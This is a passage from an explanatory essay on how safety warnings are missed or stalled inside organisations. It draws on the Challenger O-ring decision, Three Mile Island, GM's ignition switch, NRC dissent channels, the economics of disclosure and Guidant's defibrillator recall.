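All four cold flights came after Marshall raised the leak-test pressure on field joints to 200 psi, so the higher pressure, rather than the cold, could explain their damage. But the pattern also appears among the 15 flights tested at that pressure. All four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, a split like this would happen by chance about 1 time in 90. The comparison overstates the evidence a little, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights, about 65°F, was chosen after the results were known.

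The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989. The University of Waterloo uses its introduction to teach students the risk of judging a trend from part of the data. They used logistic regression, which assumes that each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by the same factor. Combining this with an assessment of how damage could lead to disaster, they estimated at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

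The 13% estimate is much less certain than the finding that cold mattered. Challenger's rings were 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight, and no flight data could show whether the same factor applied at that temperature. Other evidence conflicted. Thiokol had fired motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F without damaging the rings, but workers had tried to smooth out flaws in the putty before ground tests. Mulloy cited tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. Boisjoly's bench tests suggested that the risk could be higher than the regression implied. No one on the call could have calculated the true risk, but a chart of all the flights would have shown them that a colder launch was more dangerous.

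### Vaughan and the Rogers Commission

The Commission put much of the blame for the decision to launch on management. In its chapter on schedule pressure, it found that NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, against their own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

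The sociologist Diane Vaughan had a similar suspicion when she took up the case in 1986 as an example of organisational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how the evidence changed her mind. She checked the three most controversial rule violations that the Commission had alleged against NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules in all three cases. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews.

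In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the process by which people in an organisation come to accept departures from its standards as normal. Turner's incubation period covers the same years of accumulating signals, but Vaughan explains how people could study a signal closely and still accept it. She concluded that a mistake, not misconduct, caused the accident.

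The history of the rings before 1986 supports Vaughan's account. Managers wrote down their reasons for flying and presented them at reviews, which they would be unlikely to do if they were hiding a gamble. Thiokol's engineers accepted many of those reasons too. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions because tests showed that the rings kept contact during the first fraction of a second after ignition. Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol is also evidence against the idea that Marshall was determined to launch whatever the risk.

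Pressure better explains the decision made the night before the Challenger launch. Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation within half an hour, relying on old tests. Lund testified that he had never before heard such objections from Marshall. Mason said the remarks made little difference to him, though a manager who had given in to pressure might well say the same.

The two accounts overlap more than Vaughan's contrast suggests. The Commission also found that managers had come to accept erosion as an unavoidable flight risk, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production pressure among the sources of normalised deviance. The accounts disagree mainly over whether people knew they were breaking the rules. The Commission said that Marshall had violated a NASA requirement by not telling the shuttle programme's managers about the launch constraint,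 so Vaughan's finding on three violations doesn't clear Marshall of all of them. But if she is right about most of the decisions, stricter enforcement would not have saved Challenger, because managers could redefine what was acceptable within the rules.

### Getting away with it

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. When the shuttle flew with eroded rings and nothing happened, people concluded that the next flight was less risky because they "got away with it last time".

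A safe return is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a damaged joint has a 1% or a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight. A safe flight has a 99% chance if the 1% figure is right and a 90% chance if the 10% figure is right, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% figure by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. After seven safe flights the odds are 1.1⁷, or about 2 to 1, so the engineers should still give the 10% figure a probability of about a third. The damage itself is evidence for the 10% figure, because the joint was designed to have none.

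Luck can also hide a bad decision. Suppose two managers each approve a shuttle launch with the same kind of damaged joint, on the same evidence. One shuttle returns safely and the other breaks up. The decisions were equally risky, but only the breakup leads to an inquiry, and the safe return becomes a reason to launch again.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and because those shuttles had all returned safely, managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The history of the O-rings was closely similar. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises Vaughan's view that the same kinds of political and managerial decisions combined to cause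 both disasters.

Columbia supports Vaughan's theory less strongly than it first appears to. The official investigation also compared the accident to Challenger, but Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that made the comparison. Both accidents happened at the same agency, and Perrow's objection to studying only systems that failed also applies to them.

### Hindsight and the base rate

William Lucas, the director of Marshall, told the Commission that he would have had a different attitude before the launch if he had heard that week's testimony. The remark is self-serving, but it raises a serious objection to everything above. That account may reflect *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. The Commission could pick the O-ring memos out of a mass of other paper because it knew which part had failed. Michael Weeks, the NASA official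 who approved the joint's waiver in 1983, recalled the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

Boisjoly could not have proved that the cold would make the seals fail, even if he had known exactly how the O-rings would behave. Feynman pointed out to him that he would have been wrong about five of the six field joints. The statisticians estimated a 13% chance of failure at 31°F, so a launch at that temperature would probably have succeeded, and Mulloy's doubts about the engineers would then have looked like good judgement.

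Some of the warnings were clear at the time. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a similar failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". He wrote the memo before the accident, so hindsight did not influence it. But we can't tell from it how many equally alarming memos engineers wrote about parts that never failed.

An example shows why that number matters. Suppose an organisation records 10,000 anomalies, of which 10 are true precursors. A very good reviewer recognises 90% of the precursors (the reviewer's *sensitivity*) and dismisses 95% of the other anomalies (the *specificity*).

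| | True precursors | Other anomalies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the reviewer | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Dismissed by the reviewer | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |

Only 9 of the 509 flagged anomalies, or 1.8%, are real precursors. A manager who ignored every flag would miss nearly every coming accident, but would be right 98% of the time and so would learn to keep ignoring flags.

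Flags can still be useful, because a flag raises the chance that an anomaly is a precursor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 57. That chance is too low to justify stopping work every time. But if a thorough investigation would prevent the accident, investigating each flag is worth its cost as long as the accident would cost more than about 57 times as much as the investigation.

If a second, equally good reviewer checks the 509 flagged anomalies independently, about 33 remain flagged, of which 8 are real precursors. The chance that a flagged anomaly is a precursor therefore rises to about 25%, and a third review raises it to about 85%. These gains depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. Mulloy's flight-by-flight reviews of the O-rings added much less, because each started from the argument that the previous one had accepted.

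### Fixing the rules in advance

One remedy is to decide before a flight which observations will force a review. The first trigger for the O-rings could have been any contact with hot gas, since the design allowed none, and this would have forced a review in 1981. A later trigger could have been any erosion deeper than the predicted maximum. Erosion on the April 1985 flight was almost twice that depth. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* offers a way to calculate where to set such thresholds.

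Marshall's launch constraint was already a trigger of this kind, but it failed because the manager who imposed it could also waive it. The Commission found that no system required all levels of management to consider such waivers. A trigger is much more effective if only someone outside the project can lift it, and if that person must record the new evidence that justifies lifting it. The limit must also stay fixed unless a separate team agrees to change it. Otherwise managers will raise it to fit the latest damage, as they did with the O-rings.

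Another remedy is to look for trends across all flights, including those where nothing went wrong. NASA had little interest in this before the Challenger accident. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". After the accident, a National Academies committee reviewing NASA's hazard analysis used the O-rings as a worked example of trend analysis.

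A trend rule would have raised an alarm about the nozzle joints, where damage rose from 12% of flights to 88%, but it might not have for the field joints, the type whose failure destroyed Challenger. Field joints were damaged on one of the first eight flights inspected and six of the next 15, and an increase at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Only a comparison by temperature shows the danger clearly, and somebody has to think of making it. An organisation that searches for trends in hundreds of parts will also find many that are due to chance. Regulators who screen reports statistically face the same problem.

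Trend rules also need complete records. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, testified that the booster project did not consider O-ring erosion an anomaly and so did not log it as one, which meant that no anomaly reports tracked the problem from flight to flight. If people don't count something because they consider it normal, nobody can see that it is becoming more common.

The third remedy is to make those who want to proceed prove that doing so is safe. NASA's procedures already formally required this, since contractors had to certify in writing that their equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that on the night before the launch, he and his colleagues instead found themselves trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work. They couldn't, so they approved the launch. Nobody announced the change, and Lund said it took him several days to notice it.

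No one can prove that a rocket is completely safe, so a rule requiring such proof would ground every shuttle. A workable rule would require evidence from tests under the expected conditions, and make delay the default when there is none. No complete joint had been tested at 31°F. Delay would also have lost little time, since Thiokol had suggested at the first conference that evening that the launch wait until noon or the afternoon.

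Even this rule depends on what counts as evidence of safety. Thiokol's engineers chose 53°F as their limit because it was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. But that flight had the worst leak past a field joint's primary O-ring, and every flight at 63°F or below had damaged field joints. The engineers who argued hardest for delay were treating a near miss as proof that 53°F was safe.

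## How warnings stall inside an organisation, and the channels meant to carry them

Thiokol's engineers argued their case directly to the people who could have postponed the launch. Many warnings never get that far, even when the person who writes them is sure of the danger. In the eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, people at a reactor manufacturer, a power company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked out how operators could mistakenly deprive a reactor of cooling water, but nobody told the operators.

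### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers found a corroded reactor head in 2002, had a near miss on 24 September 1977. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, describes it in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island, also examined the event in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*.

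1. The steam generators, which draw heat out of the reactor's cooling water, lost their own water supply. The cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and its pressure rose.
2. A relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam above the water keeps the pressure steady.
3. The pressure fell again, but the valve stuck open and coolant kept escaping.
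4. At the lower pressure, water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even though the reactor was losing water.
5. The operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressurizer. They saw it rising and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.
6. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve in the same line and stopped the leak.

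The operators made this mistake because instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely. Without its steam cushion, a small change in temperature can cause a damaging surge in pressure. The event had no serious consequences, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and so had little heat to remove.

### Why Three Mile Island's operators were not told

Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors. Joseph Kelly, one of its engineers, went to Davis-Besse after the event. In November 1977 he wrote to colleagues proposing that the company tell customers when operators could safely cut back the pumps. The reply defended the Davis-Besse operators, who had acted as their training required.

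Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the matter in February 1978. He wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, and he called this very serious. A week later he sent revised instructions, which he had discussed with the department that dealt with customers, and he thought the matter was settled. But that department worried that the new instructions might overfill the system, and in August one of its managers, Donald Hallman, asked another department to resolve the question. His memo began with the risk of overfilling and mentioned an uncovered core only towards the end. The other department had not given him a proper answer when the accident happened seven months later.

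Each person at Babcock & Wilcox who handled the question passed it on or assumed somebody else was dealing with it, and no one had a deadline for answering. Nobody had decided to withhold the instructions.

Warnings stalled outside the company too. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, independently analysed the misleading water level, and his work went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. According to the Kemeny Commission, neither warning led anyone to notify the power companies that ran the reactors.

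James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had been raising concerns about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant through his regional office for months. He then bypassed his managers and met two of the NRC's commissioners on 22 March 1979. Six days later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, as the same kind of valve had earlier at Davis-Besse.

A light in the control room there went out when the system signalled the valve to close, whether or not it did. The operators believed the valve had closed and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, and much of the core was uncovered. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

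A bulletin might not have prevented the accident. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and operators under that strain might have fallen back on their training. But the correct action was simple, and crews could have practised it in the year after Dunn's memo.

After the accident, the NRC dealt with Creswell's concerns quickly. In *Safety Concerns*, Mattson (1979) divided the seven concerns among three groups and asked for answers by 15 June, 17 days after another NRC official had requested the evaluation. The agency also investigated whether the manufacturer had broken its legal duty to report defects (NRC, *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*, 1980).

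### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took about a decade to connect a weak ignition switch with airbags that failed to inflate. The switch, which GM fitted to the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars, turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine while the car was moving and disabled the power steering and airbags.

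The fullest account of GM's faulty ignition switch is *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (May 2014), by Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor. Valukas found that the switch's engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, had approved it in 2002 knowing that it fell short of GM's specifications. By 2004 GM engineers had seen cars stall, and customers and journalists soon complained of stalling too. GM opened a problem report on the Cobalt and classified the stalling as a non-safety issue.

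Valukas explained the classification by saying that people at GM generally thought a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road (quoted in Center for Auto Safety, 2014). According to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, they treated stalling as a matter of "customer convenience". A safety defect would have obliged GM to recall the cars, but fixing an inconvenience had to compete for money with every other improvement. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, disputed that the classification was an honest misunderstanding, arguing that the report had left out evidence that senior managers knew stalling was a safety defect.

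Valukas blamed the error partly on engineers who did not understand how the car worked as a whole. They knew that turning off the ignition disabled the airbags so that they would not inflate in parked cars, but did not apply this to a car that stalled at speed. GM had a committee whose members, Valukas explains, came from different engineering specialties so that they would recognise when a problem in one part of the vehicle affected another.

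Several committees considered fixes. One proposal, which GM eventually adopted as a stopgap, was to replace the slot in the key with a small hole so that the key ring would swing less. In NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas complains that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not work out who had made the decisions.

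DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch in April 2006 but kept the old part number, as Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes. Manufacturers normally give a part a new number when its function changes, so mechanics and investigators can tell the versions apart. Because the number stayed the same, GM's records showed the same switch in cars that stalled and cars that didn't.

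This misled a GM investigator who had noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and correctly suspected that the switch had changed. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), DeGiorgio denied the change in 2009, and later said under oath that he didn't remember authorising it.

| People at GM | What they knew | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
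| The switch's engineer | The original switch was too weak, and a stronger one replaced it in 2006 | By his account, he later forgot the change |
| Engineers handling complaints | The key could slip and stall a moving car | The stall also disabled the airbags |
| Investigators of airbag failures | Airbags failed in older cars but not in newer ones | The switch had changed |

Anyone who had put these facts together would have had a strong case for a recall. A few engineers in other departments had received emails about the new part (Insurance Journal, 2014), but they do not seem to have understood why it mattered. GM's last internal investigation took two and a half years, and the road-safety regulator also failed to find the pattern in its own data. By the time GM began the recall in 2014, the switch had been linked to at least 13 deaths. The recall eventually covered 2.6 million cars.

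Fortune (2014) described DeGiorgio's alleged deception as perhaps the most important cause of the delay, and Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) gives a similar account of Valukas's findings. His denial helps explain why GM's investigators stayed puzzled after 2009. But other people had classified stalling as a non-safety issue years earlier, and the investigators could have checked his answer by taking apart an old switch and a new one, which they never did. If one engineer can hide a design change for years by denying it, the company also needs a better way to track its parts.

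### Softened language and silence

A warning can lose force each time somebody summarises it for a superior, even if nobody tells an outright lie. Suppose an engineer believes that a fault has a 20% chance of causing an accident, and three managers in turn each reduce the estimate by a third to avoid sounding alarmist. The executive they report to hears that the risk is about 6% (20% × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔).

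Estimates at NASA differed by far more. Feynman reported in an appendix to the Rogers Commission's findings that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risks and managers the lowest. The managers may have sincerely trusted the shuttle more, so this doesn't prove that anybody softened a message. GM, though, trained staff to soften their language. Slides from 2008 advised them to write "issue" or "condition" rather than "problem", and to say that a part "does not perform to design" rather than call it defective.

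Psychologists have found that people are reluctant to deliver bad news even when they are not to blame for it. In a 1970 experiment, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had people take a telephone message for a stranger who was about to arrive. Some were told that the stranger had good news waiting and others that it was bad, and those with good news were more likely to pass on the full message. The messengers had no part in the news and little to lose, so an engineer reporting a fault in a manager's favourite project is probably even more reluctant.

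In 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin studied silence at work by interviewing 40 employees. Thirty-four said that at least once they had felt unable to raise something important with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. The sample was small, and keeping quiet once doesn't show a habit of silence. Still, it is easy to understand why some employees think speaking up is futile. For example, an operator at Three Mile Island complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the company did nothing.

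Deadlines and budgets give people more reason to stay silent. When GM closed its first report on the Cobalt in 2005, its reasons included the cost of the possible fixes and the time they would take. An engineer who wants to reopen such a question has to ask colleagues to delay their work for a danger they have already accepted.

### Corrective action programmes

American nuclear plants try to keep problems from being lost by putting them all through one system, called a *corrective action programme*. Federal quality rules require plants to identify and correct conditions that could affect safety. For significant conditions, plants must also find the cause, prevent a recurrence and report the matter to management. The programme typically works as follows.

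Anyone on the site can file a report, and the threshold is deliberately low, so a leaking pump and a missing label both qualify. A group of managers, often meeting every working day, grades each report by severity and gives it an owner and a deadline. A trivial fault may need only a repair, whereas a serious one requires an investigation into its causes. Staff also code reports by equipment and type of failure so reviewers can search for trends.

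At Babcock & Wilcox, such a system would have given Kelly's proposal an owner and a due date. Once that date passed without an answer, the proposal would have appeared on a list of overdue items instead of sitting in a manager's in-tray. But a reviewer who shared the company's fear of overfilling could still have rejected the proposal and closed the report on time.

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the corrective action programme recorded symptoms of corrosion and assigned tasks while a hole grew in the reactor head. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. Staff had reported deposits on the head of boric acid, which escapes with leaking coolant, but treated them mostly as a cleaning job. The plant restarted after its 2000 refuelling shutdown with some deposits still in place. Staff filed separate reports about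 clogged filters, but nobody connected them with the head.

The NRC didn't see the weakness either. Lochbaum (2016) notes in *Rapid Regulator Response* that in April 2002 the agency announced that Davis-Besse was rated one of the country's best-performing plants on the same day it reported how far the corrosion had cut into the plant's safety margins.

A low threshold also creates a backlog. If a plant closes 6,000 reports a year and has 1,500 open, the average report stays open for 1,500/6,000 of a year, or three months. If staff then file 6,600 a year while closures stay at 6,000, 2,100 reports will be open after a year, and the expected wait for a new one will be more than four months. Grading by severity keeps urgent reports out of the queue only if the grades are right. GM's stalling reports, graded as minor, would have waited alongside complaints about squeaky doors.

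Managers can shorten the queue of open reports by hiring people to fix problems or by closing reports sooner. Closing reports sooner is cheaper, and Marshall's staff did this with the O-ring entry. A plant that counts open reports should therefore also check a sample of closed ones to see whether the faults are gone.

It is hard to say how much corrective action programmes reduce accidents, because every American plant has one and the industry changed its training, equipment and oversight at the same time. The best argument for them is that they leave a record of who decided what, the kind of record Valukas could not find at GM.

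### Safety staff with a separate line to the board

An organisation can also let its safety staff bypass the managers responsible for production. Federal rules for nuclear plants require quality staff to report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule pressures. In some companies the head of safety or risk reports to the board as well as to the chief executive, so a chief executive who dislikes a warning can't keep it from the directors.

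The clearest numbers come from Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid's study of North American banks in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. This is suggestive, but banks that had the risk officer report to the board may have been more cautious in other ways. The finding also may not apply to physical hazards, since the warning signs of a bad loan differ from those of a cracked pipe.

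Safety staff can be independent on an organisation chart but not in practice. NASA created a headquarters safety office after Challenger, but the Columbia accident investigation board found that much of the shuttle's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. Safety staff also need to know what the engineers know. GM appointed a vice president for vehicle safety in 2014, but someone in that job in 2009 could have done little without learning that the switch had changed.

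### Authority to stop work

Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a task that looks unsafe without asking a manager first. It avoids the delays of escalation, so it suits dangers that develop in minutes. It would not have helped Dunn, who had no task to stop.

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to summon a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and workers make them routinely. The cord was designed mainly for quality, but the same principle applies to safety. People are more willing to raise an alarm they're unsure about when a false one takes up only a minute of a colleague's time.

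Stopping work on an oil rig can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop in April 2010, when they should have recognised from a pressure test that the well was not sealed. They accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings and carried on, and the blowout that followed killed 11 people. Fear may have played some part in the rig's culture. In a survey of crews working for its owner, Transocean, shortly before the accident, 46% felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. But the men running the test also seem to have believed the explanation, so they would have seen no reason to stop.

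### Formal dissent at the NRC

The NRC has three channels for employees who disagree with the agency. An employee working on a draft document can file a *non-concurrence*, which puts the objection on record before managers approve the draft. A *differing professional opinion* challenges a position the agency has already adopted, and the agency has opened this process to contractors as well as employees (NRC, 2023). Employees can also take a concern to a manager in person under an open-door policy.

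When an employee submits a differing professional opinion, a small panel reviews the case and reports to a senior manager, who has to give a written decision. The panel usually includes someone from a list the employee proposes. The employee can appeal the decision to a more senior official. Creswell had no such route in practice, so he went around his managers to reach the commissioners.

An employee who gets a hearing may still lose. In July 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should not run until its owner had shown the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency disagreed and rejected his appeal in September 2014. We can't count this as a failure of the process without knowing who was right, but the process took 14 months, and the plant kept running throughout.

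A 2000 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found that some differing professional opinions had gone unresolved for years. A less formal version of the process had suggested deadlines, but only one of the seven offices examined had met them. Staff also strongly believed that filing would harm their careers, and they saw many of their managers' later actions as retaliation.

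Fear of reprisal has persisted at the NRC. In January 2018 the agency circulated a 100-page study of reprisals among its own staff, written by Renee Pedersen. Lochbaum (2018) points out in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that she had run the agency's dissent programmes for many years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites staff surveys in which only 15% said they would raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. In 2015, 13% said they could not disclose a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation and chose which results to quote. Some of the other 85% may also have preferred to talk to their supervisor, which the agency asks them to do first. The surveys measure fear of retaliation rather than retaliation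 itself, but fear alone can keep staff from filing a warning.

Recent reforms have concentrated on speed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, recommended faster decisions and "off-ramps" that would settle disagreements without escalating them. In March 2026 the NRC revised the programme to cut the time each case takes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Quicker answers would remove one reason for staying silent, but not the fear of a bad appraisal. An off-ramp could also become a way of talking people out of an objection before anyone more senior hears it.

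The NRC is also changing how it screens inspection findings. Plants must still correct every violation, but the agency expects to document fewer findings of very low safety significance. That will save inspectors time, but reviewers need records of small faults to spot a trend like the one at Davis-Besse. At least one staff member filed a formal objection, called a non-concurrence, about the screening of minor findings. The staff's paper to the commissioners records the objection, so the commissioners could read it before they decided.

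## Why organisations withhold what they know

When a warning reaches a company's senior managers, they have to decide whether to tell anyone outside. Sometimes the law settles the matter, but often they can lawfully keep the warning to themselves. They have a reason to do so, because disclosure causes them problems immediately and they may never face consequences for staying silent.

### A simple model of the decision

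Suppose that disclosing a fault would cost a firm an amount *D* for certain, in repairs, lost sales and penalties. If the firm stays silent, outsiders find out anyway with probability *q*, and the firm then loses a larger amount, *L*. The expected cost of silence is *q* × *L*, so a firm that cares only about its own money discloses when

*q* × *L* > *D*, or *q* > *D* / *L*.

If *D* is 10 and *L* is 40, the firm discloses only when it puts the chance of discovery, *q*, above 10/40, or 0.25. A *safe harbour*, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report in good faith and on time, might cut *D* to 4. The firm would then disclose at any *q* above 0.10.

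Punishing concealment more harshly, by raising *L* to 100, would also lower the threshold to 0.10, but it would give firms more reason to hide the evidence well, which lowers *q*. A safe harbour doesn't have that drawback, though it can't reduce the part of *D* that comes from customers leaving.

The model omits shame and reputation. Some managers disclose because they would be ashamed not to, and a firm that hopes to sell to the same customers for decades may value a reputation for candour more than any single *D*. The model also counts harm to the public only if it raises *L*, so a firm could follow the rule and still stay silent about a fault that will kill people.

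Managers may also keep quiet because they expect to leave before a fault comes out. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it will eventually come out, but only a 10% chance that it will do so while the present managers are in their jobs. If exposure would cost the company 40, its expected loss from silence is 0.4 × 40 = 16, so it should disclose if disclosure costs less than that. Managers who count only losses during their own tenure expect to lose 0.1 × 40 = 4, so they keep quiet if disclosure costs more than 4. They can also tell themselves that they are only waiting for better evidence, since a firm can disclose later but can't take a disclosure back.

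### Why outsiders don't treat silence as an admission

According to a well-known argument, firms will disclose information even if nobody forces them to. Milgrom and Sanford Grossman reached it independently in 1981, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* and Grossman in a paper on warranties.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the "unraveling" argument, in which every firm except the least safe has a reason to disclose what it knows. In a simple case, five firms sell similar products, and each knows how safe its own product is. Buyers would value the products at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 if they knew too. If every firm stays silent, buyers pay the average, 3. The safest firm can get 5 by proving how safe its product is. Buyers then know that the silent firms' products are worth only 2.5 on average, so the firm whose product is worth 4 also discloses, followed by the firms whose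 products are worth 3 and 2. The last firm gains nothing by disclosing, and buyers correctly assume that its product is the least safe.

Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for the result: disclosure must cost nothing, and the market must know that managers always have the information. The second condition rarely holds for safety information. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that if a firm may have nothing to report, outsiders can't assume that a silent firm is hiding something. The Duke notes call this the "benefit of doubt".

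An invented example shows how large that benefit can be. Of 1,000 firms, 100 have a faulty product. Only some firms have tested their products. Those that found no fault publish the result, and all other firms stay silent.

| Share of firms that tested | Silent firms | Silent firms with a fault | Chance that a silent firm has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 90% | 190 | 100 | 53% |
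| 50% | 550 | 100 | 18% |
| 10% | 910 | 100 | 11% |

When half the firms have tested their products, a firm that knows its product is faulty can stay silent, and buyers will put the chance of a fault at 18%. If buyers knew that every firm had tested, they would infer from the firm's silence that its product was faulty. Regulators can therefore encourage disclosure by making tests compulsory, because outsiders then know that a result exists.

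Robert Verrecchia also showed in 1983 that when disclosure is expensive, even a firm with fairly good news may withhold it, which lets firms with bad news stay silent without giving themselves away. Anomalies are especially hard to disclose convincingly, because a firm that can prove its product passed a test can still hardly prove that none of its engineers has noticed anything odd.

### Guidant's defibrillators

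An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and gives it an electric shock if the rhythm becomes deadly. In 2002 the American manufacturer Guidant learned that one model, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, could short-circuit and fail to deliver the shock. Guidant changed how it made the device in April and November 2002, but didn't tell doctors or patients about the fault until May 2005.

In March 2005 a 21-year-old student, Joshua Oukrop, died while mountain biking after his defibrillator short-circuited. His doctors, Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, said they would have replaced it quickly if they had known of the fault. The New York Times' *New Report of Problems at Guidant* reports that they urged Guidant, the manufacturer, to alert other doctors and that it refused. According to Medical Device Daily (2005), Guidant's letter to physicians was dated 23 May, when the newspaper was about to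 publish the story. *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) reports that the company recalled about 29,000 devices of three models in June.

Guidant then commissioned an outside panel of doctors, engineers and statisticians. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) explains the company's reasons for staying silent. About 24,000 people had received the model, and Guidant knew of 26 failures, including Oukrop's, or roughly 1 in 900. The rate was higher among devices made before the first fix, but still low. Replacing a defibrillator requires surgery, which Guidant had concluded was riskier than leaving the old devices in place. Staff feared that a warning would lead doctors to remove devices unnecessarily.

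That argument has some force for a patient who already had the device. But Oukrop's doctors disagreed with it, and a doctor who didn't know about the fault couldn't weigh the two risks for any patient. The argument also doesn't apply to devices that hadn't been implanted. After Guidant fixed the design, doctors implanted about 4,000 of the old devices, including 1,300 that the company had shipped from its own stock. Exchanging those devices for new ones before they were implanted wouldn't have required any extra surgery.

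Guidant's policy for informing doctors helps explain the silence. As the panel read it, the company told them about a fault only if the device was failing more often than predicted and staff had found both the cause and something doctors could do about it. The predictions already allowed for some failures, so a fault could kill a patient without raising the failure rate above the prediction.

A second model, the Contak Renewal, had a similar fault. Guidant stopped shipping the faulty version in August 2004, but a company committee advised against taking back the devices already shipped. In January 2005 the committee considered withdrawing them. It also recorded the option of waiting, since doctors would have implanted most of the remaining devices before the statistics were conclusive, "making the issue of pre-implant recall moot". Myerburg and colleagues could not establish whether senior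 managers took part in that discussion.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had more information than the doctors did, including Guidant's reports of individual failures. Meier revealed in September 2005 that the company's annual report to the agency that February had shown the Prizm short-circuiting about once a month. The agency treated such reports as confidential. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* alleged that in August 2003 the company falsely told the FDA that changes to the Prizm did not affect safety. DAIC's *Defibrillator Maker Pleads Guilty to Not Reporting Safety Problems* (2010) reported that Guidant pleaded guilty to criminal reporting violations in April 2010 and agreed to pay more than $296 million.

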